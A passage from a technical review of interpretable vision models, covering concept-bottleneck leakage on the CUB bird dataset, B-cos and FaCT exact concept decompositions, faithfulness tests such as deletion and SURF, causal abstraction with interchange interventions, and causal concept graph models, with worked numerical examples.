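With voted labels, a network can get every concept right without checking any of them, by recognising the species and outputting that species' list. The standard networks in the audit matched the voted labels about 95% of the time. A network that reported only what each photograph shows would match them about 82% of the time, which suggests that these networks fill in concepts from the species.

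The 70% figures also come from networks trained on voted labels, while the 37.5% comes from the original labels. For a closer comparison, Saralajew and colleagues trained networks on both sets of labels, including a concept embedding model, a popular variant that gives its predictor a list of numbers for each concept as well as the value people see. They then trained new classifiers on the visible concept values alone, first unrounded and then rounded.

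| Network and labels | Network's own accuracy | From its concept values | From rounded values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, voted | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, original | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding model, voted | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept embedding model, original | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With the original labels, both networks are still well above 37.5%. The concept embedding model gets 15 points of its accuracy from numbers that people don't see. The ordinary bottleneck's predictions mostly go through its visible values. With voted labels, rounding those values lowers accuracy by less than a point, so small differences like 0.62 against 0.58 hardly matter. The pattern of yeses and noes is enough to identify the species, so rounding would not solve the problem here.

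Saralajew and colleagues next limited how much of the photograph each concept value could depend on. They trained these networks only on voted concept labels, then again predicted the species from the concept values.

| Area that can affect a value | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
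| 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the species information therefore depended on more of the image than a small patch. Joint training with 33-pixel patches raised species accuracy to 55%, but concept accuracy fell to 70.6%. The 42.8% is close to what the human labels support, but this doesn't show that the values contain the same information as the labels. Small patches also hide real shapes and patterns, and the networks differ in more than patch size.

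### Whether a value depends on the part it names

When each value comes from a 33-pixel patch, researchers can find the exact patch responsible. Saralajew and colleagues checked how often that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the named part, in images 224 pixels wide.

| Named part | Voted labels | Original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
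| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With voted labels, the network computed body, wing and tail concepts mainly from the head. A bird's head is often enough to identify its species, and because voting gives every photograph of a species the same labels, the head is then enough to predict them all. The network relied less on this shortcut with the original labels. The tail and leg concepts still did badly, probably in part because tails and legs are small and near the edge of the bird.

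The concept embedding model uses the whole photograph, so researchers tested it by blurring the named part. On a scale from 0 to 1, this lowered the concept's value by an average of 0.034, compared with 0.017 for blurring a random area. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, with almost nothing in the concept values to explain the change.

Earlier tests suggested the same conclusion. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues published saliency maps in which "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird and "leg colour" did not depend on the leg, though they cautioned that such maps may not suit concept bottlenecks. Saralajew and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Qihan Huang and colleagues, in which most concepts failed a location test in eight kinds of network.

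Taking a concept's features only from inside the named part doesn't fully solve this. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) tested this approach with late-layer features and used the resulting concepts to certify predictions. For concept combinations absent from training, 13.8% of the certificates were wrong. Late-layer features can depend on pixels outside the part, as in prototype networks.

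Changing a wing value computed from the head changes the species scores, so the network causally uses that value. But the value also contains evidence about the head, and therefore about the species, which the name "wing" doesn't indicate. Capsule poses had the opposite problem, since the final score did not depend on what they encoded.

If the predictor has learned to treat the wing value as evidence about the species, a person who checks the wing and corrects the value may erase evidence that came from the head. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections, so the audit doesn't show how often this causes mistakes on CUB. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested corrections on other images by replacing all the concept values with the true ones. Accuracy rose for three designs, including one with rounded values, but fell sharply for a fourth.

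### Removing leakage or putting it somewhere else

Some researchers don't want to remove all leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that concept lists are usually incomplete, so a network often needs some leakage to be accurate and respond well to corrections. If two species share every listed concept, for example, a network without leakage can't tell them apart. Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be harmless, but want researchers to find its source before crediting a network's accuracy to the concepts.

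Havasi and colleagues instead give the extra information its own units. Their network has rounded concept values plus a few unnamed yes-or-no values, which can carry whatever the concept list leaves out. They report that this improves accuracy without harming concept predictions or corrections. The unnamed values may mean nothing to people, but because they have no names, nobody mistakes them for a concept such as wing colour.

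Researchers can also measure leakage and penalise it. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for concept bottlenecks, scores each concept by

leakage = max(0, I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)

Here I is mutual information, ĉ is the network's concept value, c is the true one, y is the label, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label. With four equally common species, H(y) is 2 bits. If two of them have red wings, the true "red wing" label gives 1 bit of information about the species. If the network's "red wing" value is different for each species, it gives 2 bits, so its leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

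*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty based on this score to the training loss and reports a drastic reduction in leakage. But the score compares only amounts of information. If a network computes "red wing" from the head and gets it right every time, its leakage is 0, even though the value doesn't depend on the wing.

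### GlanceNets

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) defines a good concept value as one that depends on a single property of the scene, regardless of the others, and rises or falls steadily with that property. The network has a decoder, and training gathers the concept values for each class around a central point. Given the same concept labels, GlanceNets came closer to this definition than ordinary concept bottlenecks in 13 of 15 comparisons, usually with similar accuracy.

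To prevent leakage, a GlanceNet also rejects unfamiliar images, meaning those whose values lie too far from every class's centre or that the decoder reconstructs poorly. Marconato and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even experiment with networks trained only on 4s and 5s. They measured leakage as twice the distance between the accuracy and 50%, so 0% leakage means the accuracy matched random guessing. Leakage was about 28% for a concept bottleneck, about 2% for a GlanceNet, and around 30% for a GlanceNet without the rejection step.

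The rejection step therefore accounts for nearly all of the reduction in leakage. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the test images, and those images received random labels. Even if the other 15% had leaked at the full rate, the total would have been only 0.15 × 30% = 4.5%. The concept values still contained the extra information, but the network didn't use it on the images it rejected. Rejection helps with kinds of images that were missing from a network's training. It is unlikely to help much with the bird networks, which leak on familiar species, because Marconato and colleagues set the thresholds to accept 95% of the training images.

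### Prototype-Grounded Concept Models

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, April 2026) combines concepts with prototypes so that people can check what each concept means. The network divides an image into parts, matches each part with prototypes, and takes its concept values from the best-matching prototypes. A table lists every prototype's picture next to its concepts. If the picture shows a 1 but the table lists its concept as "5", a person can see the mistake and correct the table.

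The network calculates each prototype's features from its picture, so the features can't contain anything the picture lacks. Halfway through training, it replaces every prototype's picture with the most similar part of a real training image. Colamonaco and colleagues rely on rounding the concept values to prevent leakage.

Researchers tested whether the table helps people find errors by giving a network wrong labels for 30% of the 3s and 4s in a set of coloured digits. Some prototypes then had the wrong concepts. Removing those prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their concepts raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. So the network uses the entries in the table, and people can use the pictures to find the wrong ones, at least for simple digits.

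On CUB, the new network named 63.4% of birds correctly, almost the same as a comparable concept bottleneck (63.6%). But the design's safeguards are much weaker on this dataset. Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole photograph as a single part, so a wing concept can still depend on the head. They also trained the new network on the internal values of another network that had already learned to recognise the species, and the new network's decoder reconstructs those values instead of the photograph. A person can look up the training photograph that goes with "red wing", but it shows the bird's head as well as its wing.

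## Networks whose output splits exactly into concept contributions

A person can check the last step of a concept bottleneck by hand, but the layers that compute "red wing" from the pixels are as hard to interpret as those of any other network. B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele proposed in 2022, change every layer so that, for any one image, the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix multiplied by the pixels. Each class score is therefore an exact sum of pixel contributions.

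### From one unit to the whole network

An ordinary unit adds a constant to its weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. A B-cos unit has no constant, and its weights w always have length 1. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, give its output for an input x as

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

Here w · x is the weighted sum of the inputs, and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. B is a fixed number above 1. Take B = 2 and w = (0.6, 0.8):

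- The input (3, 4) points in the same direction as w. The sum is 5, the cosine is 1, and the output is 5.
- The input (5, 0) is just as long but points elsewhere. The sum is 3, the cosine is 0.6, and the output is 1.8.

A unit therefore gives a large output only when its input resembles its weights. This pushes training towards weights that look like patterns in the data.

Once the input is known, the cosine is just a number, and it can be folded into the weights. For (5, 0), the unit acts like an ordinary weighted sum with weights 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), and 0.36 × 5 is again 1.8. Each layer then becomes a matrix, and the matrices multiply together:

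y = W_n ⋯ W_2 W_1 x = W(x) x

The matrix W(x) differs from image to image. A pixel's contribution to the "school bus" score is its value multiplied by its entry in the matrix's "school bus" row.

Exactness alone is easy to achieve. An ordinary network without bias terms also reduces to one matrix per image, because replacing negative values with zero is the same as multiplying each value by 0 or 1. The B-cos design additionally encourages weights that people can recognise.

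### How FaCT adds concepts

Pixel contributions show where the evidence is, but not what it is. FaCT therefore inserts a sparse autoencoder into a trained B-cos network. At each image position, it does three things:

1. It multiplies the layer's values by a learned matrix, keeps only the largest results (usually 16 or 32) and sets the rest to zero. These are the concept values, from a list of 8,192 or 16,384.
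2. It multiplies the concept values by a second matrix to approximate the original values.
3. It passes the approximation to the later layers in place of the original.

Because of the third step, every prediction has to go through the concepts. The concepts have no names in advance, unlike the values in a concept bottleneck, and people interpret them from the images that activate them most.

The autoencoder has no constants either, so a class score is exactly the sum of its concepts' contributions, and a concept's value is exactly the sum of its pixels' contributions. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" score. In another, the network mistakes a basketball photograph for volleyball, and concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contribute to both scores. All classes use the same list of concepts, so their scores can be compared concept by concept.

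Adding the concepts lowered accuracy, compared with the original B-cos networks, by less than three percentage points on ImageNet and less than one on CUB, the bird dataset.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also measured whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. They took the internal values of another vision model, DINOv2, at the pixels that contributed to the concept and compared them between images. They then subtracted the result for randomly chosen pixels from the average similarity. In the last block of a ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the B-cos network's own units. The measurement mostly covers the 5% of images that activate a concept most, so a concept could score well and still respond to something else at moderate strength.

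In a user study, 38 volunteers looked at the top ten images for each concept and rated how interpretable it was on a five-point scale. They rated FaCT's concepts well above the B-cos network's own units. Early-layer concepts scored about half a point higher when raters also saw maps of which pixels contributed. But this comparison focuses on concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without the pixel maps, and each group had only about four raters. Some of those averages were probably low by chance and would have risen with new raters anyway.

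### Why an exact sum can mispredict an intervention

Suppose a network's output is x1 × x2, with x1 = 2 and x2 = 3. The output is 6, and there are many ways to write it as a weighted sum of the two inputs:

| Weights on x1 and x2 | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1.5 and 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

All three splits are exact. But setting either input to 0 lowers the output by 6, and no row gives the correct drop for both inputs. The even split is off by 3 for each input.

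The output of a single B-cos unit also splits exactly into contributions from its inputs. With weights w = (0.6, 0.8), B = 2 and the input (3, 4), the first component contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, for a total of 5.

| Input set to 0 | Its contribution | New output | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Second | 3.2 | 1.08 | 3.92 |

Removing one input also turns the vector away from w, which shrinks the weight on the other input. In FaCT, deleting a concept can likewise change the weights that later layers apply to all the remaining concepts. The contributions describe exactly how the network computed its score for this image, but not what the score would be without one of the concepts. An exact sum can therefore still fail the agreement condition, which requires an explanation to predict the effect of an intervention.

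Kumar and Ahuja (2026) write in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that merging the explanation with the model "eliminates the need for faithfulness checks". That is true if the only question is whether the explanation reproduces the output. Finding out what happens when a concept changes still requires an experiment.

### Deleting concepts in order of importance

The usual experiment deletes concepts in order, starting with those the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the class score should fall quickly. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did this on eight test images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. Deleting concepts in order of their exact contributions lowered both the class score and the accuracy faster than following the rankings from two approximate measures of importance. The advantage was largest in early layers. One of the approximate measures,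 Sobol indices, estimates importance by perturbing many concepts at random. It was at a disadvantage because there were so many concepts that the researchers used only four rounds of perturbations instead of the usual 32, and even this took more than 32,000 runs per image.

In an early layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. The cause was a small set of concepts that were active on every image, probably because the autoencoder used them to store the layer's average values. These concepts receive large, exact contributions but don't distinguish one image from another. When the researchers kept them from being deleted, accuracy no longer collapsed, and the exact contributions still gave the best ranking.

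So the contributions are a good guide to which concepts matter most, but they may not predict how much each one matters, because a ranking can be right even when every amount is wrong. In the B-cos unit above, the second input has both the larger contribution and the larger effect, yet both contributions are smaller than the effects. A stricter test would be to delete one concept at a time and compare the fall in the score with that concept's contribution.

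Hong, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-ICE*, which appeared at a computer vision conference in 2026, ran a similar test with a random order as the control, the comparison missing from the capsule studies. Bi-ICE replaces the final classifier of a trained network. A set of concept vectors competes for the patches of the image, and the module then rebuilds each patch as a mixture of concepts. The score for class i is

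score_i = Σ_k (average share of concept k) × (weight of concept k for class i)

Adding the module hardly affects accuracy on ImageNet, where a vision transformer scored 76.4% with it and 76.5% without it. On CUB, the module raised accuracy from 87.7% to 90.1% without concept labels and to 90.3% with them.

For the test, Hong and colleagues trained the module on 50 bird species with 20 unnamed concepts. Accuracy fell faster when they deleted concepts in order of importance than in random order, and rose faster when they added them in that order. The gap widened when they trained with a stronger preference for sparse concepts, but sparsity would widen it even if the importance ranking were no more accurate. If only three of 20 concepts matter for an image, deleting by a perfect ranking removes one of them first, while deleting at random first removes one at about the fifth deletion on average.

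The explanations also leave out part of the formula, because their importance values are the shares without the class weights. For a photograph of a Brandt's cormorant, the concept "black legs" has a value of 0.66 at one patch and "grey legs" has 0.31. These shares don't depend on the class, so an explanation of why the bird is *not* a gull would contain the same numbers. A concept with a large share and a class weight near zero would look important but contribute almost nothing. The full product is available from the network and would be the better number to show.

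### Measuring faithfulness without deletion

Kumar and Ahuja think deletion tests are unreliable in general, because nobody knows which value makes a concept absent without disturbing the others, and the altered state may be unlike anything the network has processed. This objection is weaker for most of FaCT's concepts, because they are sparse and therefore zero most of the time. It applies fully to the concepts that are never zero, and the collapse in accuracy after deleting them may be partly due to the unfamiliar state.

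Their alternative, SURF, evaluates explanations that people add to a finished network's last layer. For each class, it multiplies each concept's value by its stated importance and adds up the products. It then compares these sums with the network's scores for all classes. One of its two error measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. This measure is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if no class has a nonzero probability in both.

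To check the SURF measure, they started from a perfect explanation, the last layer's own weights, and made it worse in two stages. They compared SURF with two earlier methods, which first reconstruct the layer's values from the concepts. The table shows the error in the probabilities.

| Explanation | ICE's method | ConceptSHAP's method | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.865 | 0 |
| Random importances | 0 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
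| Random importances and concepts | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

ICE's method doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect that they are random. ConceptSHAP's method trains a small network to recover the layer's values, and it rates the random explanation the best of the three. Like a probe, the added network can extract the answer from concepts that explain nothing.

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven ways of finding concepts, with five concepts per class, in a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 kinds of object. A sparse autoencoder did best, with an error of 0.195. ICE's explanations matched the network's top class 98.9% of the time but had an error of 0.628, while CRAFT's matched it 90.6% of the time and had an error of 0.878. An explanation can therefore match the network's top class and still badly misstate the evidence for it. Most of these methods find each class's concepts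 using only images of that class, which may be why they do badly on the other classes' scores.

Unlike deletion, SURF tests whether an explanation reproduces the output on real images. An explanation can pass this test and still name the wrong feature, as in the earlier example, where the formula 2b matched 2a on every bird. SURF also assumes that the scores are a weighted sum of the layer's values, so it can't test explanations of earlier layers.

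### Splitting units that respond to unrelated things

Some networks avoid the multiplication problem, at least in their last step. The Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM) scores each class by adding up the values of at most five features, each with a weight of exactly 1. Lowering a feature by 4 therefore lowers the score of every class that uses it by exactly 4. But one feature may respond to several unrelated things. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) splits such features into separate concepts without retraining the network.

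The method uses the training photographs from a feature's classes that the network classifies correctly. For each photograph, it records how much of each earlier unit's grid is active, then compresses this record to one number chosen to separate the classes. It groups these numbers into clusters, using a standard statistical criterion to set how many. Each cluster becomes a separate concept, and each class keeps the concepts its photographs belong to. On average, features split into 2.6 concepts on CUB and 4.9 on ImageNet.

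Suppose a feature belongs to both the western gull and sports car classes, and has a value of 4 on a photograph of a gull. QPM adds 4 to both scores. After the split, only the gull score gets the 4, and the car score gets the value the feature has when it detects nothing.

To test the splits against a known answer, Norrenbrock and colleagues trained QPMs on a mixture of 200 bird species and 196 car models. In all three convolutional networks, no concept contained both birds and cars after the split. This is an easy test, because the compression step uses the class labels and birds differ from cars more than most classes differ from each other. Within CUB, splitting raised the average similarity between species that share a concept, based on human descriptions, only from 0.64 to 0.70. Dividing each feature's classes into two groups of similar species also gave 0.70.

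They also measured whether splitting removes false evidence for unlikely classes. They had the network return a list of possible labels long enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. On ImageNet, at a rate of 88%, MonoQPM's lists were on average 66% as long as QPM's. Much of the improvement doesn't depend on finding the right concepts, though. On CUB, a score for how plausible the wrong labels remained fell from 2.75 to 1.97 with MonoQPM and to 2.00 with the simple division into two groups. On cars, the simple division did better, scoring 1.39 against MonoQPM's 1.47.

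MonoQPM also uses the network's class scores to decide which concept is present. It finds the highest-scoring class among those that share the feature and activates the concepts that include that class. This keeps the top prediction the same, but the concept then depends partly on the prediction it is supposed to explain. If a parked car in the background made the feature respond, and the gull still had the highest score, MonoQPM would report the gull concept.

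## Whether such models reveal causal structure

Suppose two people each write half of a collection of 1s and 7s. One uses a thick pen and writes 7s nine times out of ten. The other uses a fine pen and writes 1s nine times out of ten. Stroke width then matches the label in 90% of the pictures, but only because the two writers use different pens and mostly write different digits.

Whether stroke width causes the output of a network trained on this collection depends on the network's weights. That is a separate question from whether stroke width makes a digit a 7, which it doesn't, whatever the network computes. A network that sorted digits purely by width would be right 90% of the time, but only 10% of the time if the writers exchanged pens. Saying that it output 7 because the stroke was thick would correctly explain the network's output but would be wrong about what makes a digit a 7.

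### Swapping values between two images

Researchers often use causal abstraction to study the first question. They draw a small diagram of how the network might reach its answer, then test whether changing a variable in the diagram has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The usual test, an interchange intervention, copies a unit's value from the network's run on one image into its run on another, as activation patching does, and compares the result with the diagram's prediction.

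A network might have one unit, b, for the bar at the top of a 7 and another, w, for stroke width. It computes b + 3w − 1.5 and answers "7" if the result is positive. The answer depends only on the bar in one possible diagram and only on whether the stroke is thick in another.

| Values inside the network | b | w | Score | Answer | Bar diagram | Width diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pen 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
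| Thick-pen 7 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The 1, with w copied from the 7 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| The 1, with b copied from the 7 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Both diagrams fit the two original pictures, but only the width diagram predicts the results of the swaps. A diagram's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps whose results it predicts correctly. Here it is 100% for the width diagram and 0% for the bar diagram.

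That 100% depends on which pictures we swap. For a stroke of medium width (w = 0.4), the score is −0.3 without a bar and 0.7 with one, so the bar decides the answer and the width diagram is wrong. Strictly, neither diagram is an abstraction of this network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes causal abstraction as a relation that either holds or doesn't, whereas Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats accuracy on swaps as a graded score. Even a perfect score on all possible swaps is weaker than full abstraction because, as *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows, swaps only cover values that some input produces.

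The same test can serve as a training goal. *CAuSE* (2025) describes interchange intervention training, in which a network learns to respond to swaps as a chosen diagram does. If we chose the bar diagram, training would penalise our network whenever copying a stroke width changed its answer.

### Several diagrams for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one diagram can pass such tests. They trained tiny networks on logical functions so that they could check every possibility. One function was XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR either by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepting either.

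In a network with two middle layers of three units each, they tested two candidate algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, in a total of 159 places in the network. When they started from parts of the network instead, they found 85 sets of units and connections that computed XOR on their own, with an average of 536 consistent readings each. Widening the middle layers from two units to five raised the median number of matches between algorithms and places in the network from 8 to 3,700.

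They found the same problem in a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. In its last few layers alone, they found 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' behaviour. Many of these circuits may differ by only a connection or two, so the count probably overstates how different the explanations are. The two XOR algorithms are a clearer case of conflicting explanations because their intermediate steps differ.

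Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help much, since it could mean rejecting a completely different account for having one extra unit. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions, and many remained. A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation is adequate if it lets researchers predict and control the network. Wu and colleagues had already defended swap tests this way, after Makelov and colleagues objected that a swap can act through a normally dormant pathway.

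The pragmatic reply is reasonable if the competing diagrams also make the same predictions for new situations. Someone who wants to know what happens when the writers exchange pens needs to choose between the bar and width diagrams, but may not care which of two sets of units encodes the width.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a stronger view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, and that a faithful account must match its internal values layer by layer as well as its outputs. This requirement would rule out many accounts that match only the outputs. But someone still has to choose how the network's numbers correspond to a diagram's variables, such as "thick stroke". Much of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found comes from that choice.

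### When the translation does the work

In the simplest version of causal abstraction, each variable in the diagram matches its own set of units. Networks often spread a property over many units, so researchers now usually learn a map between units and variables. Distributed alignment search passes a layer's values through a reversible map, swaps some of the results, and applies the map in reverse. It trains the map to make the network agree with the diagram as often as possible.

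Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map between diagram and network can be arbitrarily complex, almost any diagram that solves the task fits any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that some setting of the layer can produce each output. A complicated enough map can then do the computation that the diagram attributes to the network, by identifying the input, finding the answer the diagram requires, and setting the layer to values that produce this answer.

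In practice, such maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task of completing sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. The proof only shows that a suitable map exists, not that training will find it or that it will work on new examples. The experiments are more worrying because the maps reached this accuracy on examples they hadn't been trained on. Maps limited to rotations came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

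*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that simple maps can mislead too. Suppose a layer has two values, g and s. The first, g, is 1 for thick strokes and −1 for fine ones, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second, s, determines the answer, which is "7" if s is positive. A "1" drawn with a fine pen gives (g, s) = (−1, −0.5) and a "1" drawn with a thick pen gives (1, −0.5), so the network correctly answers "1" for both.

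Rotating the layer by 45 degrees gives new values proportional to g + s and g − s. For the fine-pen 1, g + s is −1.5 and g − s is −0.5. For the thick-pen 1, g + s is 0.5. Copying this 0.5 into the fine-pen run and converting back gives g = 0 and s = 0.5, so the network answers "7". The swap makes it look as if thick strokes produce 7s, although copying g alone would not have changed the answer. This happens because the rotation mixes g, which only records width, with s, which only controls the answer.

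Sutter and colleagues found such features in real language models, using maps slightly more flexible than rotations. In one model, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature that seemed to represent carrying the one in two-digit addition. Swapping it changed the tens digit as expected, but removing the two directions that encoded it lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left accuracy at 99.1%. The feature could therefore control the answer even though the model hardly needed it. However, backup components may have hidden some of the damage from removing it.

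In a network that is interpretable by design, the designers decide in advance which unit stands for a concept such as stroke width. An experimenter can therefore swap that unit's value directly, without first training a map to locate the concept. The swap measures what the unit does in the network, but it can't confirm that the label is accurate, because the unit's value may carry other information about the image.

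### What images and labels leave open

The second question is harder because different causes can produce the same pictures. At least three arrangements would produce our collection. The writer could determine both the pen and, 90% of the time, the digit. The digit could come first, with people choosing a thick pen for 90% of 7s and a fine pen for 90% of 1s. Or, implausibly, the pen could come first and lead people to write a particular digit. All three give 45% thick 7s, 45% fine 1s, 5% fine 7s and 5% thick 1s, and differ only in what would happen if someone intervened.

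| What causes what | 7s if everyone uses a fine pen | Thick strokes if everyone writes 7s |
|---|---|---|
| The writer determines both | 50% | 50% |
| The digit determines the width | 50% | 90% |
| The width determines the digit | 10% | 50% |

A network can fit the pictures and labels perfectly without containing anything that distinguishes these rows, and more pictures of the same kind wouldn't help. Handing out pens at random would rule out the last row, and assigning digits at random would separate the first two. Recording who wrote each digit would also help if the writers sometimes changed pens. Otherwise, nobody could separate the writer's effect from the pen's. Using background knowledge takes even less effort, since everyone knows that the pen doesn't determine which digit someone writes.

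De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, add background knowledge of this kind to a concept bottleneck. They point out that a model that predicts lung cancer from both "cough" and "smoker" could make it seem that coughing less would prevent cancer. They first use a standard algorithm to find which concepts are statistically linked. The data often don't determine a link's direction, so they then ask a language model with access to relevant documents to choose one or discard the link. They ask ten times and take the most common answer. The resulting graph determines which concepts the network may use to predict which others.

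De Felice and colleagues report that their networks match known causal relations better than other concept networks do, with similar accuracy. The improvement comes largely from the documents and the language model they use, so it is only as reliable as those sources. The researchers also don't claim to recover the true equations that connect the concepts.

Another approach is to make assumptions about how causes produce images. Under suitable assumptions, a network can provably recover the hidden properties behind its data, apart from their order and scale. Some results guarantee recovery only of blocks, which are groups of values that together describe one property or object. One such result requires the blocks to vary independently, but stroke width and digit are not independent in our collection.

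Recovering blocks doesn't determine what each value inside them means. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proved that any reversible change inside a block preserves what interventions mean, as long as people intervene on whole blocks and keep track of which block is which. For example, if one network stores width and slant separately and another stores two mixtures of them, setting both values together can have the same effect in each network, but setting only one does not.

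Mixing values from different blocks removes the guarantee. Suppose one unit is 1 if the stroke is thick and another is 1 if there is a top bar. A second network replaces the first unit with one that is 1 if exactly one of these properties is present. To make the stroke thin in this network, we would have to set that unit to 0 for the digit 1, which has no top bar, and to 1 for the digit 7, which has one, so no single setting makes the stroke thin for both. Zaghw and colleagues showed that every change of representation outside the class they describe breaks the match for at least one set of concepts, although the match may survive for a particular set. They tested the idea only in a small synthetic experiment, where interventions transferred approximately between separately trained networks.

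### Causal Concept Embedding Models

In an ordinary concept bottleneck, correcting one concept never changes another. *Causal Concept Embedding Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024), published in its final version as *Causal Concept Graph Models* (2025), proposes a network in which concepts can depend on each other.

The network treats the label as one more concept and works in three steps:

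1. It computes a separate vector from the image for each concept.
2. It uses each vector to make a first estimate of that concept.
3. It predicts each concept again, from its own vector and the first estimates of the concepts that the graph lists as its parents.

The network also learns the graph during training. Training starts from how well each concept's labels predict another's, removes weak links, and penalises loops. People can trace a prediction back through a chain of concepts. If they set a concept's value, the network ignores that concept's parents and recalculates everything that depends on it.

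The table shows average accuracy over all concepts, including the label. Checkmark and dSprites are synthetic datasets, and the concepts for CIFAR-10 came from an automatic method.

| Network | Checkmark | dSprites | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.2% | 99.5% | 79.6% | 94.9% |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.3% | 99.6% | 79.0% | 92.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 89.1% | 99.5% | 79.2% | 92.0% |
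| Learned graph | 88.2% | 99.4% | 78.2% | 93.3% |
| Graph from a separate algorithm | 89.4% | 99.4% | 78.4% | not run |

The graph lowered accuracy by at most two points compared with an ordinary network, and it made corrections more useful. On CelebA, correcting seven groups of concepts raised accuracy on the remaining ones by about 15 points. The other concept networks matched that gain only after people had corrected every concept.

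Dominici and colleagues also tested whether they could stop one concept from affecting another by fixing the values between them. In their network, the effect fell to exactly zero on every dataset, while in the other concept networks it stayed at 98% to 106% of its original size. The zero follows from the design, because a change to the first concept has no other route to the second. The result confirms that the graph controls how changes spread.

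Dominici and colleagues state explicitly that the graph describes the network's reasoning. In their example, a model infers smoking from lung cancer and then predicts a heart attack from smoking. An arrow from lung cancer to smoking would correctly describe this model, even though smoking actually causes lung cancer. Similarly, an arrow from "thick stroke" to "7" would correctly describe a network that sorts digits by stroke width.

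Their CelebA examples show that the arrows need not resemble real causes. In one learned graph, "attractive" is a direct parent of "wearing lipstick". In another example, setting "wearing lipstick" to true changes "attractive" from false to true. Setting a concept can't change its parents, so the two examples probably come from different trained networks with different graphs. Both networks may have fitted the photographs well, since the data only show that the two labels tend to occur together.

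The graph may also omit part of the network's computation. Like a concept embedding model, the network passes on numbers that people don't see, so an arrow shows that one concept feeds into another, but not all the information that passes between them.

### What would have happened with another pen

People often ask counterfactual questions about a classifier, such as "Would it still have classified the digit as a 7 if the writer had used a fine pen?" Setting the network's width unit to "fine" may not answer this question, because a different pen would also have changed other things in the picture, and the network might respond to those too.

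Suppose thick pens leave ink blots on 60% of digits and fine pens on 30%. A concept network answers "7" if it detects a thick stroke or a blot. It has just answered "7" for a thick-pen digit with a blot. With a fine pen it would have given the same answer only if the blot had still been there, and the data are compatible with different probabilities of that:

- If a blot with one pen says nothing about whether the other pen would have left one, the probability is 30%.
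- If every digit that would blot with a fine pen would also blot with a thick one, then 30 of every 60 blotted thick-pen digits would have blotted anyway, so the probability is 50%.

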